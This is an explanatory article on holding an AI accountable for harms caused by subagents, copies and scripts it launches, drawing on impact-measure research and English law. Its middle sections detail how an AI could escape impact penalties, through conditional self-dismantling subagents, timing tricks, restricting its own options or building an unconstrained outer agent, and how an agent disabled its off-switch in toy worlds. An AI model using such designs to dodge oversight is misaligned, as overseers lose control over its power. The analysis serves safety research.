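# Holding an AI accountable for the downstream effects of agents it creates

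## What does it mean to count the effects of agents that an AI creates?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can change the world through other agents as well as by its own actions. It can hand part of a task to a second AI, start copies of its own program, help to train the model that will replace it, or leave a script running on a server. A created agent is anything that an AI launches or builds and that then acts without further instruction from it. The AI that launched or built the agent is its creator. When a created agent does harm, someone has to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the creator. This problem arises for AI safety researchers trying to measure how much an AI changes the world and for lawyers asking who should pay.

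### Kinds of created agent

A subagent takes on part of its creator's task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes an orchestrating agent that delegates parts of a job to subagents. A subagent may also delegate, so that A instructs B and B instructs C. Some delegated tasks end at once and others run for days or weeks. The delegating agent may monitor the work continuously, periodically or only when an event triggers a check, so a subagent can easily still be working after its creator has finished.

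A copy runs the same program as its creator, often with the same goal. It receives its own inputs from the moment it starts, so its behaviour can diverge from the original's. Shutting down the original does not stop the copy.

A successor takes over from its creator or is meant to replace it, so it is intended to act after the creator stops. It may run for years and may be more capable than the AI that helped build it. The creator may also have contributed little to it, perhaps some training data or a few changes to code that many people wrote.

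A self-running tool, such as a scheduled script, repeats a fixed procedure until someone removes the tool, even after the circumstances that justified the procedure have changed. Calling a script an "agent" stretches the word, and Tomašev and colleagues mostly leave simple subroutines out of their account of delegation. But a rule that covered subagents and not scripts would give creators a reason to write scripts instead.

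### The storage example

Suppose a firm tells an AI to cut its storage bill. The AI launches a cleaning agent, a subagent with the job of finding data that nobody needs. The cleaning agent writes a script that runs every night and deletes files. The bill falls, and both AIs finish their work. On day 30 the script deletes records that a partner firm needs, and the partner loses 100 units. (The unit is arbitrary. It is there so that different rules give comparable numbers.)

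Counting these effects requires a rule for how much of the 100 to attribute to the first AI, which never touched the records but set in motion everything that did. Zero looks too low, since any AI could then avoid responsibility by delegating. The full 100 may be too high, since the cleaning agent chose the method and the firm chose to use the AI. Some rules divide the 100 into shares, while others hold several agents fully responsible at once, so the total exceeds 100.

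### Three senses of "accountable"

Much of the confusion on this subject arises because "accountable" has several meanings. In one sense, an AI is accountable if its own objective contains a penalty for the harm. This penalty doesn't compensate anyone, but it can change the AI's decision about whether to launch the cleaning agent. The AI makes that decision on day 0, so the penalty can only reflect the harm it predicts.

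"Accountable" can also refer to a share of responsibility that someone assigns on day 31, once the facts are known. A responsibility measure is a rule that gives each agent a share of the outcome or a degree of responsibility for it. Both the first AI and the cleaning agent can have a share. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for chains of delegation under which each agent answers for the whole task it accepted and cannot shift the blame to a subcontractor. If A delegates a task to B, B subcontracts it to C, and C's work causes A a loss, then A holds B liable and B seeks recourse from C.

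Legal liability, by contrast, falls on people and firms. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, took the same view in a legal statement that Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates to 7 July 2026. In the storage example, a court could order the firm to pay all 100 even if a responsibility measure put most of the blame on the two AIs. Or nobody might have to pay, because no person or firm breached a duty.

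### Penalising impact

The idea of putting a penalty in the objective comes from work on side effects. In a standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else the robot might break. The paper therefore discusses an "impact regularizer", a general penalty on changing the environment.

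An impact measure is a number for how much an AI changes the world compared with some alternative course of events. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the resulting objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is the impact measure, and μ sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. R has no limit, and if u had none either, the AI could accept an enormous R in exchange for an even larger u.

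Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lower bill in the storage example is worth 40 to the AI (u = 40) and that the deletion costs the partner 100, which R counts in full if it includes the deletion at all. If R includes the deletion, launching the cleaning agent scores 40 − 100μ, which is worse than doing nothing when μ is above 0.4. If R leaves the deletion out, launching scores 40 whatever μ is, and the AI launches the agent. The penalty can therefore change the decision only if R includes what the script does a month later.

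Choosing μ is also difficult. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an AI with too high a μ does nothing useful, while one with too low a μ may cause large unintended changes. A cautious designer could start with a high μ and lower it until the AI begins to do its task. This works only if the AI is both useful and safe at some range of values, and if people can tell when μ has left that range. Long-delayed harms make this harder to tell, since an AI may foresee a consequence that its overseers do not.

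R also has to be defined. One option Armstrong and Levinstein propose is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference, over all combinations of values, between a combination's probability if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off. The quantities are varied so that an AI that took over a large part of the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of them. It is less clear whether the partner firm's records would show up in them.

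### Compared with what?

The alternative course of events is the baseline, and researchers have tried three main ones.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When penalized for changes from the starting state, the agent knocks the dish off, because eating the sushi is irreversible and the penalty counts every irreversible change, whoever causes it. An AI managing file storage with this baseline would have a reason to stop employees from saving new files.

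Using inaction from the start as the baseline avoids that fault. It compares the actual world with one in which the AI never did anything or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, was never successfully switched on. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI is not penalized for the meal. But this baseline causes a problem in a second simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, where an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Some offsetting is desirable, as Naiff and Goel observe. For example, a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries should close it again.

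*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at the current step and takes the AI's earlier actions as given. The agent is then penalized only once for lifting the vase off the belt, at the same moment it is rewarded, so it has no reason to undo its work. But doing nothing can be harmful. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car that will crash if it does nothing as it enters a curve.

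Delayed effects are a bigger problem for this baseline, and they are the effects that matter most when an AI creates agents. Suppose the AI puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so there is little to penalise. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase because the action is in the past. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens for some steps after an action if the AI then does nothing. The designer runs one simulation from the state with the action and another from the state without it, and compares the two.

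In the storage example, only the first AI is idle during the rollout. The cleaning agent and its script keep running, so a long enough rollout reaches the deletion. Turner and colleagues ran theirs to the ninth step, which at one step per day is three weeks before the deletion. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the two simulations at every future step, with weights that shrink by a constant factor each step. If the factor is 0.9 per day, everything from the deletion onwards gets under 5 percent of the total weight, but if it is 0.996, the share is about 89 percent. Whether the loss matters therefore depends on a technical setting that nobody would choose with partner firms in mind.

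### Attainable utility

After choosing a baseline, the designer has to define what counts as a difference from it. Turner and colleagues use attainable utility, which is how well the AI could do at a given goal if it switched to pursuing that goal. They pick a set of goals, work out the attainable utility of each after the action and after doing nothing, and add up the absolute differences to get the penalty. If a factory robot could score 10 on keeping the floor clean after doing nothing, and 7 after spilling paint, that goal adds 3 to the penalty. An action that raised the score to 13 would also add 3.

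Penalising gains in attainable utility as well as losses discourages an AI from resisting shutdown. An AI that expects its operators to turn it off could raise its attainable utility on nearly every goal by hiding from them or disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise either action.

The goals need not resemble what people care about. In one of Turner and colleagues' simulated worlds, five goals with random rewards were enough to produce the cautious behaviour they wanted. The same experiments show that a one-step comparison handles delay badly. In one world, the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. With "stay switched on" as the goal and the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the agent's attainable utility is 250 if it disables the switch at the first step. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so its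 attainable utility is 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The version of the method without rollouts did disable the switch.

Attainable utility depends on what the AI itself can do. If the partner firm's loss on day 30 barely changes the first AI's own abilities, it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Naiff and Goel report that an AI can even avoid a penalty for gaining power if it builds a subagent to hold the power instead.

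These experiments use toy worlds, and the method is not a standard part of training language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects during evaluation. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

### Causes and foreseeability

In law, a but-for cause is an act without which the outcome would not have happened. In the storage example, the but-for causes include the firm's original instruction, the launch of the cleaning agent, that agent's decision to write a script, and perhaps the partner's failure to keep a backup. Many acts can meet this test, and it provides no way to rank them.

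The test can also find no cause. Suppose three scripts each delete one backup, and losing any two makes the records unrecoverable. If any one script had not run, the other two would still have caused the harm. English courts make an exception for some cases like this. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the Taskforce's statement, explains that it can be enough that a party in breach of its duty "materially contributed" to the damage.

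A proximate cause is one that the law treats as close enough to a harm to hold someone responsible for it. The Law Commission calls a similar requirement "legal causation", which depends on whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of the conduct. A defendant may also argue that an unconnected later event, called an intervening cause, broke the chain of causation between the conduct and the harm.

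A harm is reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough that a careful person would take it into account when deciding what to do. Courts set different thresholds. The Law Commission explains that in English negligence law, even a very small risk can qualify, and the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable. It gives the example of a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests without harming anyone, then injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. It is still foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might somehow hurt a child.

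How foreseeable a harm is therefore depends greatly on how it is described. It is easy to foresee that a script that deletes files will some day delete a file somebody needs, but not easy to foresee that this script will delete this partner's records on day 30. Impact measures have a similar problem, because R can include the deletion only in as much detail as the AI's model of the future does.

### Why environmental review is a useful comparison

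United States federal agencies have faced a similar problem since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act began requiring them to examine the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them. Suppose an agency approves a motorway junction. A developer then builds houses beside it, and the residents drive more and draw on the local water supply. The agency built none of the houses, but few of them might exist without the junction. Agencies and courts have had to decide which of these later consequences count as effects of the decision, and how to treat a large project that is proposed as a series of small ones.

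This case resembles the storage example fairly closely. Like an AI with an impact penalty, a reviewer has to judge a project's effects in advance, and the "no action" alternative serves as the baseline. Other parties also make their own choices between the decision and the harm. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a developer is a legal person who can be held responsible in court for the houses, while the cleaning agent that wrote the script can't be held responsible for anything.

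## How can a created agent escape a penalty on its creator's impact?

An AI that is penalized for gaining power has a reason to let another agent hold the power instead. Whether this avoids the penalty depends on how the designer calculates it. In theory, it works when the penalty is based on attainable utility. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the U = u − μR objective, argued this in a series of posts collected in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

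### The formula

Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in situation s as

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ_R |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)|.

Here R is one of the goals the designer picks to measure impact, not the impact measure in U = u − μR. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Q_R(s,a) is the attainable utility for goal R, the total reward the AI can expect if it takes action a now and then does whatever earns the most R. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The vertical bars make gains and losses count equally, and Σ_R sums over the goals.

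Turner and colleagues then divide this sum by Σ_R Q_R(s,∅), so that the penalty does not depend on the scale of the goals' rewards. They subtract the result, multiplied by a weight λ, from the task reward. Armstrong can ignore these steps because he reduces the sum itself to zero.

Suppose one goal in the storage example is for the first AI to hold as many of the firm's passwords as possible. The AI has no plans to collect passwords, but the penalty depends on how many it could collect if it dropped its task and tried. To use invented numbers, it could collect 10 after a step of doing nothing and 16 with an obedient cleaning agent to help, so launching that agent adds 6 to the penalty.

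### Why launching the agent can cost nothing

Armstrong's argument relies on that "if". The creator can build an agent that behaves one way if the creator switches to a measuring goal and another way if it carries on with its task. The penalty depends only on the first behaviour, but the creator never switches, so the agent always behaves the second way.

1. The creator gives the new agent a special instruction for its first step. If the creator has started to pursue one of the goals R, the agent dismantles itself. Otherwise it does whatever best serves the creator's real task.
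2. The penalty for the launch depends on Q_R(s, launch). By definition, this is what the creator could achieve if it pursued R from the next step on. In that case the new agent dismantles itself, and the creator is where it would have been without it. So Q_R(s, launch) = Q_R(s,∅) for every R, and the penalty is zero.
3. The creator does not in fact switch, so the new agent gets on with the task.
4. From then on the creator does nothing. Its action at every step is ∅, and the penalty is |Q_R(s,∅) − Q_R(s,∅)| = 0, whatever the new agent does.

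In the password example, the first AI could collect 10 passwords whether or not it launches the cleaning agent. The cleaning agent could then collect every password in the firm, and the penalty would still be zero, because the goal counts only passwords that the first AI holds.

### Which assumptions matter

The self-destruction is convenient but not necessary. The created agent only needs some way to help or hinder its creator so that the creator's attainable utility stays what it would have been anyway. It can also wait to see which goal the creator has switched to, so it only has to match the attainable utility for that goal, not for every goal at once.

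The more important assumption is that the created agent knows what its creator is doing. One commenter objected that the definition looks circular, because the creator's best action depends on the created agent's response, which in turn depends on the creator's best action. Armstrong replied that the creator wrote the program, so it knows how the agent will respond, and could give the agent read access to the creator's mind. In a simple world, a crude signal is enough. If every good plan for R starts with walking, the created agent only has to notice whether its creator moves.

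Armstrong also assumed that the creator can build the agent in a single step. This let him separate the penalty for having the agent from the penalty for making it, which he thought was the part of his argument most open to criticism. A half-finished robot that its creator can still reprogram is useful for many goals, so it may raise Q_R during construction. His remedy is to write the restrictive program first, make it hard to change, and build the robot around it. He does not prove that this is always possible, but argues that a superintelligent AI would probably find a way, since nobody has shown that it can't. This is much weaker than the rest of his argument. The one-step assumption suits software better than robots, because a single command can launch a finished program.

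The last assumption is that the created agent, once free, does not serve any measuring goal better than the creator could have done alone. If it did, the creator's best way to pursue that goal would be to let the new agent work, and Q_R would rise at the launch. So, as another commenter observed, the creator has to build and release an agent that is slightly worse than itself at every measuring goal.

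In the comments on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Krakovna suggested that the designer choose goals that any created agent is bound to achieve. One such goal awards points for every state of the world except the one just before the agent is launched. If the penalty also compares later steps, launching the agent would be penalised. Armstrong doubted that a designer could pick such goals without first defining what a created agent is. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state.

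Armstrong also replied that a penalty above zero is not enough to deter the launch, because almost any useful action carries some penalty and the designer has to set the penalty's weight low enough to allow useful work. If building a finely tuned agent incurs a smaller penalty than doing the job directly, the AI will build the agent. Krakovna agreed that this comparison has to be considered.

### Two buttons and a one-way door

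Armstrong's main example is a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A robot moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. It can assemble three parts lying beside it into a second robot with the same abilities. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button in the east, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. A one-way door just before the button lets robots through eastwards but not back.

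The only measuring goal awards 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, which stands in for some dangerous ability. The robot starts 8 turns away from the button, so its attainable utility for this goal is γ⁸. Armstrong doesn't specify a value for γ, but if γ = 0.9, the attainable utility is 0.43.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot assembles the second robot without leaving its square, so it stays 8 turns from the red button whether it works or idles, and it incurs no penalty. It then installs a program that tells the new robot to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that. It attaches the legs last. The two idle turns keep the new robot out of its creator's way, so the creator could still walk to the red button in 8 turns, and its attainable utility is still 0.43. The creator then idles for good, and the new robot is free to act as it likes.

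Armstrong's first example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), shows how much power can pass to a subagent this way. A robot has to walk down a very long corridor to a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and once the robot reaches one, it can teleport anywhere from then on. The measuring goal gives a reward of Ω for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. When the robot is k moves from a teleporter, its attainable utility is Ωγ^(k+1), so it is penalized for every step closer or farther away. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter, as the designer hoped.

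The robot can instead build a second robot and then idle. The second robot takes three turns to walk two squares to a teleporter and jump to the blue button. If walking the corridor takes over three turns longer than building, the first robot does better by building, and the world then contains a robot that can go anywhere.

Inaction rollouts narrow this loophole. They limit the created agent roughly as much as the inaction baseline does, where the results are more mixed.

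### A limit on gaining power

In the two-button world, nothing changes unless the creator acts, so the attainable utility under the inaction baseline stays at 0.43 throughout. If the penalty covers only gains in attainable utility, the robot is penalized whenever it comes within 8 turns of the red button.

The short corridor to the blue button runs close to the red one. To avoid the penalty, the robot has to follow a winding corridor for 28 turns, for a discounted reward of γ²⁸, or 0.05. A second robot can take the short corridor and arrive in 9 turns, for a reward of 0.39. Building it gives a higher reward if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

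The second robot passes beside the red button on its way. It could press the button on its next turn, so its own attainable utility for the measuring goal is 0.9. But the penalty depends on the creator's attainable utility, and the creator is still 8 turns away.

An obvious fix is to add the created agent's attainable utility to the penalty. Armstrong objects that the designer would then have to specify in advance what counts as a created agent. The creator could instead roll a boulder down the corridor. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes little sense, and a robot programmed only to go straight ahead is not very different from a boulder.

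To escape the penalty, the creator has to launch an agent that it can't command. If the second robot obeyed orders, the creator could tell it to go south as it passed the red button. That ability would raise the creator's attainable utility to 0.9 and incur a penalty of 0.47. This is an unfortunate property in a safety measure, and an awkward one for proposals that use the penalty to keep AIs corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge).

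The second robot can come as close to the red button as it likes, but it still can't press it. If the button lay in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot going that way had to press it, the creator's best plan for the measuring goal would be to wait for the second robot to get there. The creator's attainable utility would rise as the second robot approached, and so would the penalty, so the second robot would have to go the long way round. The penalty therefore no longer stops the second robot from gaining the ability to press the button, only from using it. In the teleporter world, the second robot may also gain the power to teleport, as long as it never uses that power to reach the red button.

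### A limit on losing power

A penalty on losses is much harder to escape. Armstrong moves the red button so that the robot starts 15 turns away, which gives a baseline of γ¹⁵, or 0.21. He also removes the legs from the spare parts, so the creator must give up its own legs to build a second robot that can walk.

Once the creator does this, it can't reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls to 0 and it incurs a penalty of 0.21. An independent second robot can't make up the loss. The creator still can't earn the reward if the robot stays off the button, and if the robot presses the button, it uses up the one-time reward and the creator's attainable utility is 0 from then on.

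The creator can avoid the penalty by keeping command of the second robot. A robot without legs can still get the red button pressed if it can order another robot onto it. The penalty protects this ability, so the creator may build a helper only if it keeps the ability through that helper.

In general, a creator and a created agent that both pursue a goal can do at least as well as a creator that pursues it while the created agent follows a fixed program. The pair is therefore at least as powerful as the creator measured alone. If the penalty covers losses of power, the pair's loss can't be larger than the creator's, so limiting the creator's loss also limits the pair's. But if it covers gains, the creator's measured gain can be zero while the pair's is enormous.

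Attainable utility preservation, the full method of Turner and colleagues, penalises both gains and losses. To escape the penalty, the creator needs a helper that it controls to some extent, but not enough to raise the creator's attainable utility. In the 8-turn world, a second robot with the only pair of legs could stay near the red button and press it on command, but always take exactly 8 turns to do so. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card.

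His extreme example is a creator sealed inside the agent it has built. The outer agent would obey the inner one, but only in circumstances that never arise. The inner agent therefore has the right amount of power as the penalty measures it, while the outer agent is in effect the same AI with fewer restrictions. Such a design is harder to achieve when the penalty uses many measuring goals, because it has to satisfy many conditions at once. But the penalty doesn't have to reach zero. It only has to be lower than the penalty for other ways of doing the task.

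### Three measures compared

Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it refers to a particular agent's abilities. Attainable utility is indexical, and so is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed. They define a state's reachability as γ^N if the agent needs N steps to get there and 0 if it can't get there. The penalty is the average fall in reachability, over all states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

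Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures compare each value in a list with its baseline and add up the results. Relative reachability counts only decreases, while attainable utility counts changes in both directions. Either measure could use either rule, so a designer could protect the attainable utility measure from created agents by penalising only decreases. That would also remove the penalty for resisting shutdown.

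Armstrong and Levinstein built the third measure, which they call "twenty billion questions", from quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka. It depends only on the state of the world, so a change counts the same whichever agent caused it.

| Measure | What it penalises | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Gains and losses in the creator's ability to pursue the chosen goals | Escaped | Mostly escaped: the limit on gains fails, the limit on losses holds |
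| Relative reachability | Losses in the creator's ability to reach states | Escaped | Holds |
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the chosen quantities, whoever causes them | Escaped | Holds |

All three fail under the stepwise baseline for the same reason. Once the creator does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, and any measure of the distance between them is zero. (If the world involves chance, the two can differ by luck, and the penalty partly measures randomness.)

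The last column makes the lower two measures look safer than they are. Naiff and Goel point out that relative reachability still lets an AI gain power through a created agent, and that a powerful enough AI can do a lot of damage while keeping its options open. The twenty billion questions measure imposes no penalty for building an agent until something in the wider world changes. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could take over and set every quantity to any value it liked, so their measure has to stop the AI before it gets that far. The inaction baseline also brings back offsetting, as with the rescued vase.

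### Turner's repair

In a comment on the *Appendix* post, Turner described the problem as an AI making the formal measurement of its power stop tracking its actual power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. Later in February 2020, he proposed, as a fix, dropping the list of measuring goals and penalising the AI for becoming better able to pursue its own task reward.

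This blocks the first argument. Under the old penalty, the creator could let its helper limit the creator's ability to pursue R, because the creator had no use for R. The penalty now measures the creator's ability to earn its own task reward. If the creator could earn 10 without a helper, the helper would have to keep that figure at 10, so there would be little point in building one. The creator's actual objective is its task reward minus a penalty, so it can never score higher on that objective than it could on the task reward alone. The measured ability is therefore an upper limit on what the creator can gain.

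Turner further revised the penalty so that it covers only gains, ignores reward that the AI collects immediately, and scales with how much the AI would lose by idling for a step. In the off-switch world, the original one-step method disables the switch at any weight λ up to 1, while the revised version did so only at weights up to 0.125. This was encouraging, but that world has no created agents.

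The repair still compares each action with doing nothing. Armstrong, building on a point from another participant, Ofer, found a way to exploit that. Once the created agent exists, the creator can still avoid the penalty by doing nothing. To avoid a penalty for building the agent as well, the creator makes the agent's behavior depend on when it is finished. If the creator finishes on schedule, the agent holds it back for one turn and then starts the task. If the creator finishes one turn late, the agent starts at once.

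Suppose the creator takes 5 turns to build the agent, which then needs 9 turns to reach the blue button. If the creator finishes on schedule, the agent waits one turn before setting off, which delays the reward by a turn, to turn 5 + 1 + 9 = 15. If the creator pauses for a turn during the building, the agent sets off immediately, and the reward still arrives at turn 6 + 9 = 15. At every stage, carrying on and doing nothing lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty is zero.

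Turner expected this to be another fixable design flaw, like several earlier ones that critics had thought fatal. He granted that its persistence through all his other changes was some evidence that it was harder to fix. In a later discussion, he considered it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution existed, but said he had not thought about it very hard.

Krakovna raised a different objection, that the repair fails to penalize ordinary side effects. She imagined an AI tasked with designing new viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at its task, but not from accidentally letting a virus escape. Similarly, in the storage example, losing the partner firm's records does not make the first AI better at cutting bills, so the partner's loss of 100 adds nothing to the penalty.

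### Restricting one's own choices

Armstrong came to think that created agents were the clearest case of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what an AI could do, so the AI can lower it by restricting what it will be able to do. In the two-button world, the robot could disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then go straight down the short corridor, past the red button, without ever being able to step onto it. Its attainable utility would not rise, and it would not need a second robot. Armstrong mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the sirens.

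A ban on launching agents would therefore not be enough. Naiff and Goel add that an AI could persuade a person to do the work instead. In general, a measure of what an agent could do becomes weaker once the agent can restrict its own future choices, because it can give up the options that raise the penalty and keep the ones it means to use.

One response is that a better measure needs some notion of responsibility. A commenter on Armstrong's illustrated post asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends partly on Carl's age, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. The attainable utility penalty has no such rules and treats a created agent like any other part of the world. The commenter also considered removing the comparison with inaction, but thought this would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the goals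 used to measure impact.

Turner disagreed and called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement. The twenty billion questions measure gives his view some support because, under the inaction baseline, it counts a created agent's effects without assigning responsibility to anyone. It does not divide the partner firm's 100 between the first AI and the cleaning agent, but a penalty meant only to discourage the launch may not need that division.

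### Tests in trained systems

Armstrong's argument is about an ideal planner that calculates its penalty exactly and considers every option. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trained system would find the same escape. Turner suggested in 2020 that coding Armstrong's gridworld would be a good project for a newcomer to AI safety, and Krakovna believed that Armstrong was already working on it. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still listed whether a capable enough agent would break these measures as a question for future work.

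Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), extended tests of the penalty from toy gridworlds to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. With only one random measuring goal, the AI finished its task while avoiding many side effects. This is good evidence that the penalty can prevent accidental damage, but it doesn't show what an AI would do if it could build a helper to get round the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), concluded that early results in the field looked promising for some kinds of side effect but that important problems remained.

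*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents do favours for one another, and some of these favours harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so some of the added safety came from helping less. The penalty applies to harm done, not to what an agent is able to do, so the result neither supports nor undermines Armstrong's argument. Testing that argument directly would require training an AI with an attainable utility penalty and giving it the means to launch other agents.

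## Would counting everything that follows the launch solve the problem?

The obvious reply to Armstrong's escape is to measure what happens to the world, whoever causes it, instead of what the creator can do. The "twenty billion questions" measure already works this way, so it would count the loss of the partner firm's records if they were among the quantities it tracks.

Counting everything that follows the launch works in the storage example if the designer looks far enough ahead. But it also holds the first AI responsible for a great deal that nobody would want to blame on it.

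### Looking far enough ahead

Turner and colleagues compare their inaction rollouts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this ignores whatever happens after that step. A 7-day rollout ends with the partner's records intact whether or not the AI launches the cleaning agent, so the later loss doesn't count. A single check on day 60 would detect the loss, but it would miss a harm that began on day 30 and ended on day 50.

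Krakovna and colleagues, who compare every step, give each simulation the value

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where V_k is the value k steps into the rollout and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. In their own measures, V is the agent's ability to reach a state or a goal. In an outcome-based measure, V can be the condition of the partner's records, worth 100 while they exist and 0 afterwards. The simulation without the launch then has the value 100 and the one with the launch has 100(1 − γ³⁰), so the difference is 100γ³⁰. With γ = 0.9 per day, that leaves 4.2 of the 100 units.

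The lower bill is worth 40 to the AI, so the amount counted determines how large μ, the weight on the penalty, must be for the AI to decide against the launch.

| How the designer looks ahead | Units counted | The penalty deters the launch if μ is above |
|---|---|---|
| One check on day 7 | 0 | No value is enough |
| One check on day 30 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Every day, γ = 0.9 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Every day, γ = 0.996 | 88.7 | 0.45 |

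A designer who kept γ at 0.9 could still prevent the launch by setting μ to 10. But an immediate change of only 5 units would incur a penalty of 50, which is more than the lower bill is worth, so the AI would also give up a lot of harmless work. Raising γ is better, but the simulation then has to correctly predict months of behavior by the cleaning agent and its script. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator because their worlds were small grids.

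### What the creator does next

The rollout also assumes that the creator does nothing after the launch. Lindner and colleagues object that this prevents an agent from planning a series of actions. For example, when an agent evaluates a jump, the simulation leaves out the landing.

Suppose the first AI plans to inspect the script on day 10 and remove it. The rollout leaves out the inspection, so the penalty for launching the script is the same whether the AI supervises it or abandons it. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot leaves the front door open on its way to the shops and the wind knocks over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door afterwards.

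A worse problem arises on day 10. The stepwise inaction baseline compares removing the script with doing nothing, which at that point leads to a deletion 20 days later. Removing the script therefore changes the future by 100 × 0.9²⁰, or 12.2 units. If the measure counts changes in both directions, the AI's penalty for preventing the harm is almost three times its penalty for setting it up. Counting only losses would avoid this, but the designer would then have to decide which changes are losses.

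Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction in the rollout with another policy, such as the one the AI is actually following. The inspection on day 10 would then count in the AI's favour. Armstrong had found that if the simulated creator behaves differently from the real one, the created agent can watch for the difference. It behaves well as long as its creator acts as in the simulation, and does what it likes otherwise. Simulating the creator's real policy prevents this, but the penalty then depends on the policy, which itself depends on the penalty.

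### Effects that nobody could predict

The further ahead a designer looks, the more unrelated events the penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge, since everything an AI does or fails to do has some effect on the whole future. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, changes sides partly because of that, and decides the result. They don't think the breakfast should count as high impact, because many other trivial things could have changed the result of an election that close.

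Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities estimated in advance. Before the election, nobody can tell which way apricots will push the vote, so each result is about as likely with them as without them. But launching a file-deleting agent makes it predictably more likely that somebody will lose files. This comparison is close to the legal test of reasonable foreseeability, and environmental law also sets limits on remote effects. They thought the idea was promising, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it.

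The approach makes the penalty depend on how well the AI predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI that has trouble predicting an event will give it similar probabilities with and without its own involvement. They consider this helpful because it screens out accidental effects. But a creator could also use it to avoid the penalty, since launching an agent it understands poorly may look like a smaller impact than launching one it understands well. Naiff and Goel add that an AI has a reason to alter its model of the world until it believes its impact is low.

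Very good prediction causes the opposite problem. If the baseline is a single course of events, an AI that can trace chaotic effects in detail will find that every action changes the future enormously. Lindner and colleagues expect such an AI to do nothing, unless the designer lowers the weight on the penalty so far that it no longer prevents serious harms either.

Some predictable effects don't matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI calculates that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human is trivial compared with that shift. The chosen quantities therefore have to reflect what people care about, and someone has to work out what that is.

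### Other people's choices

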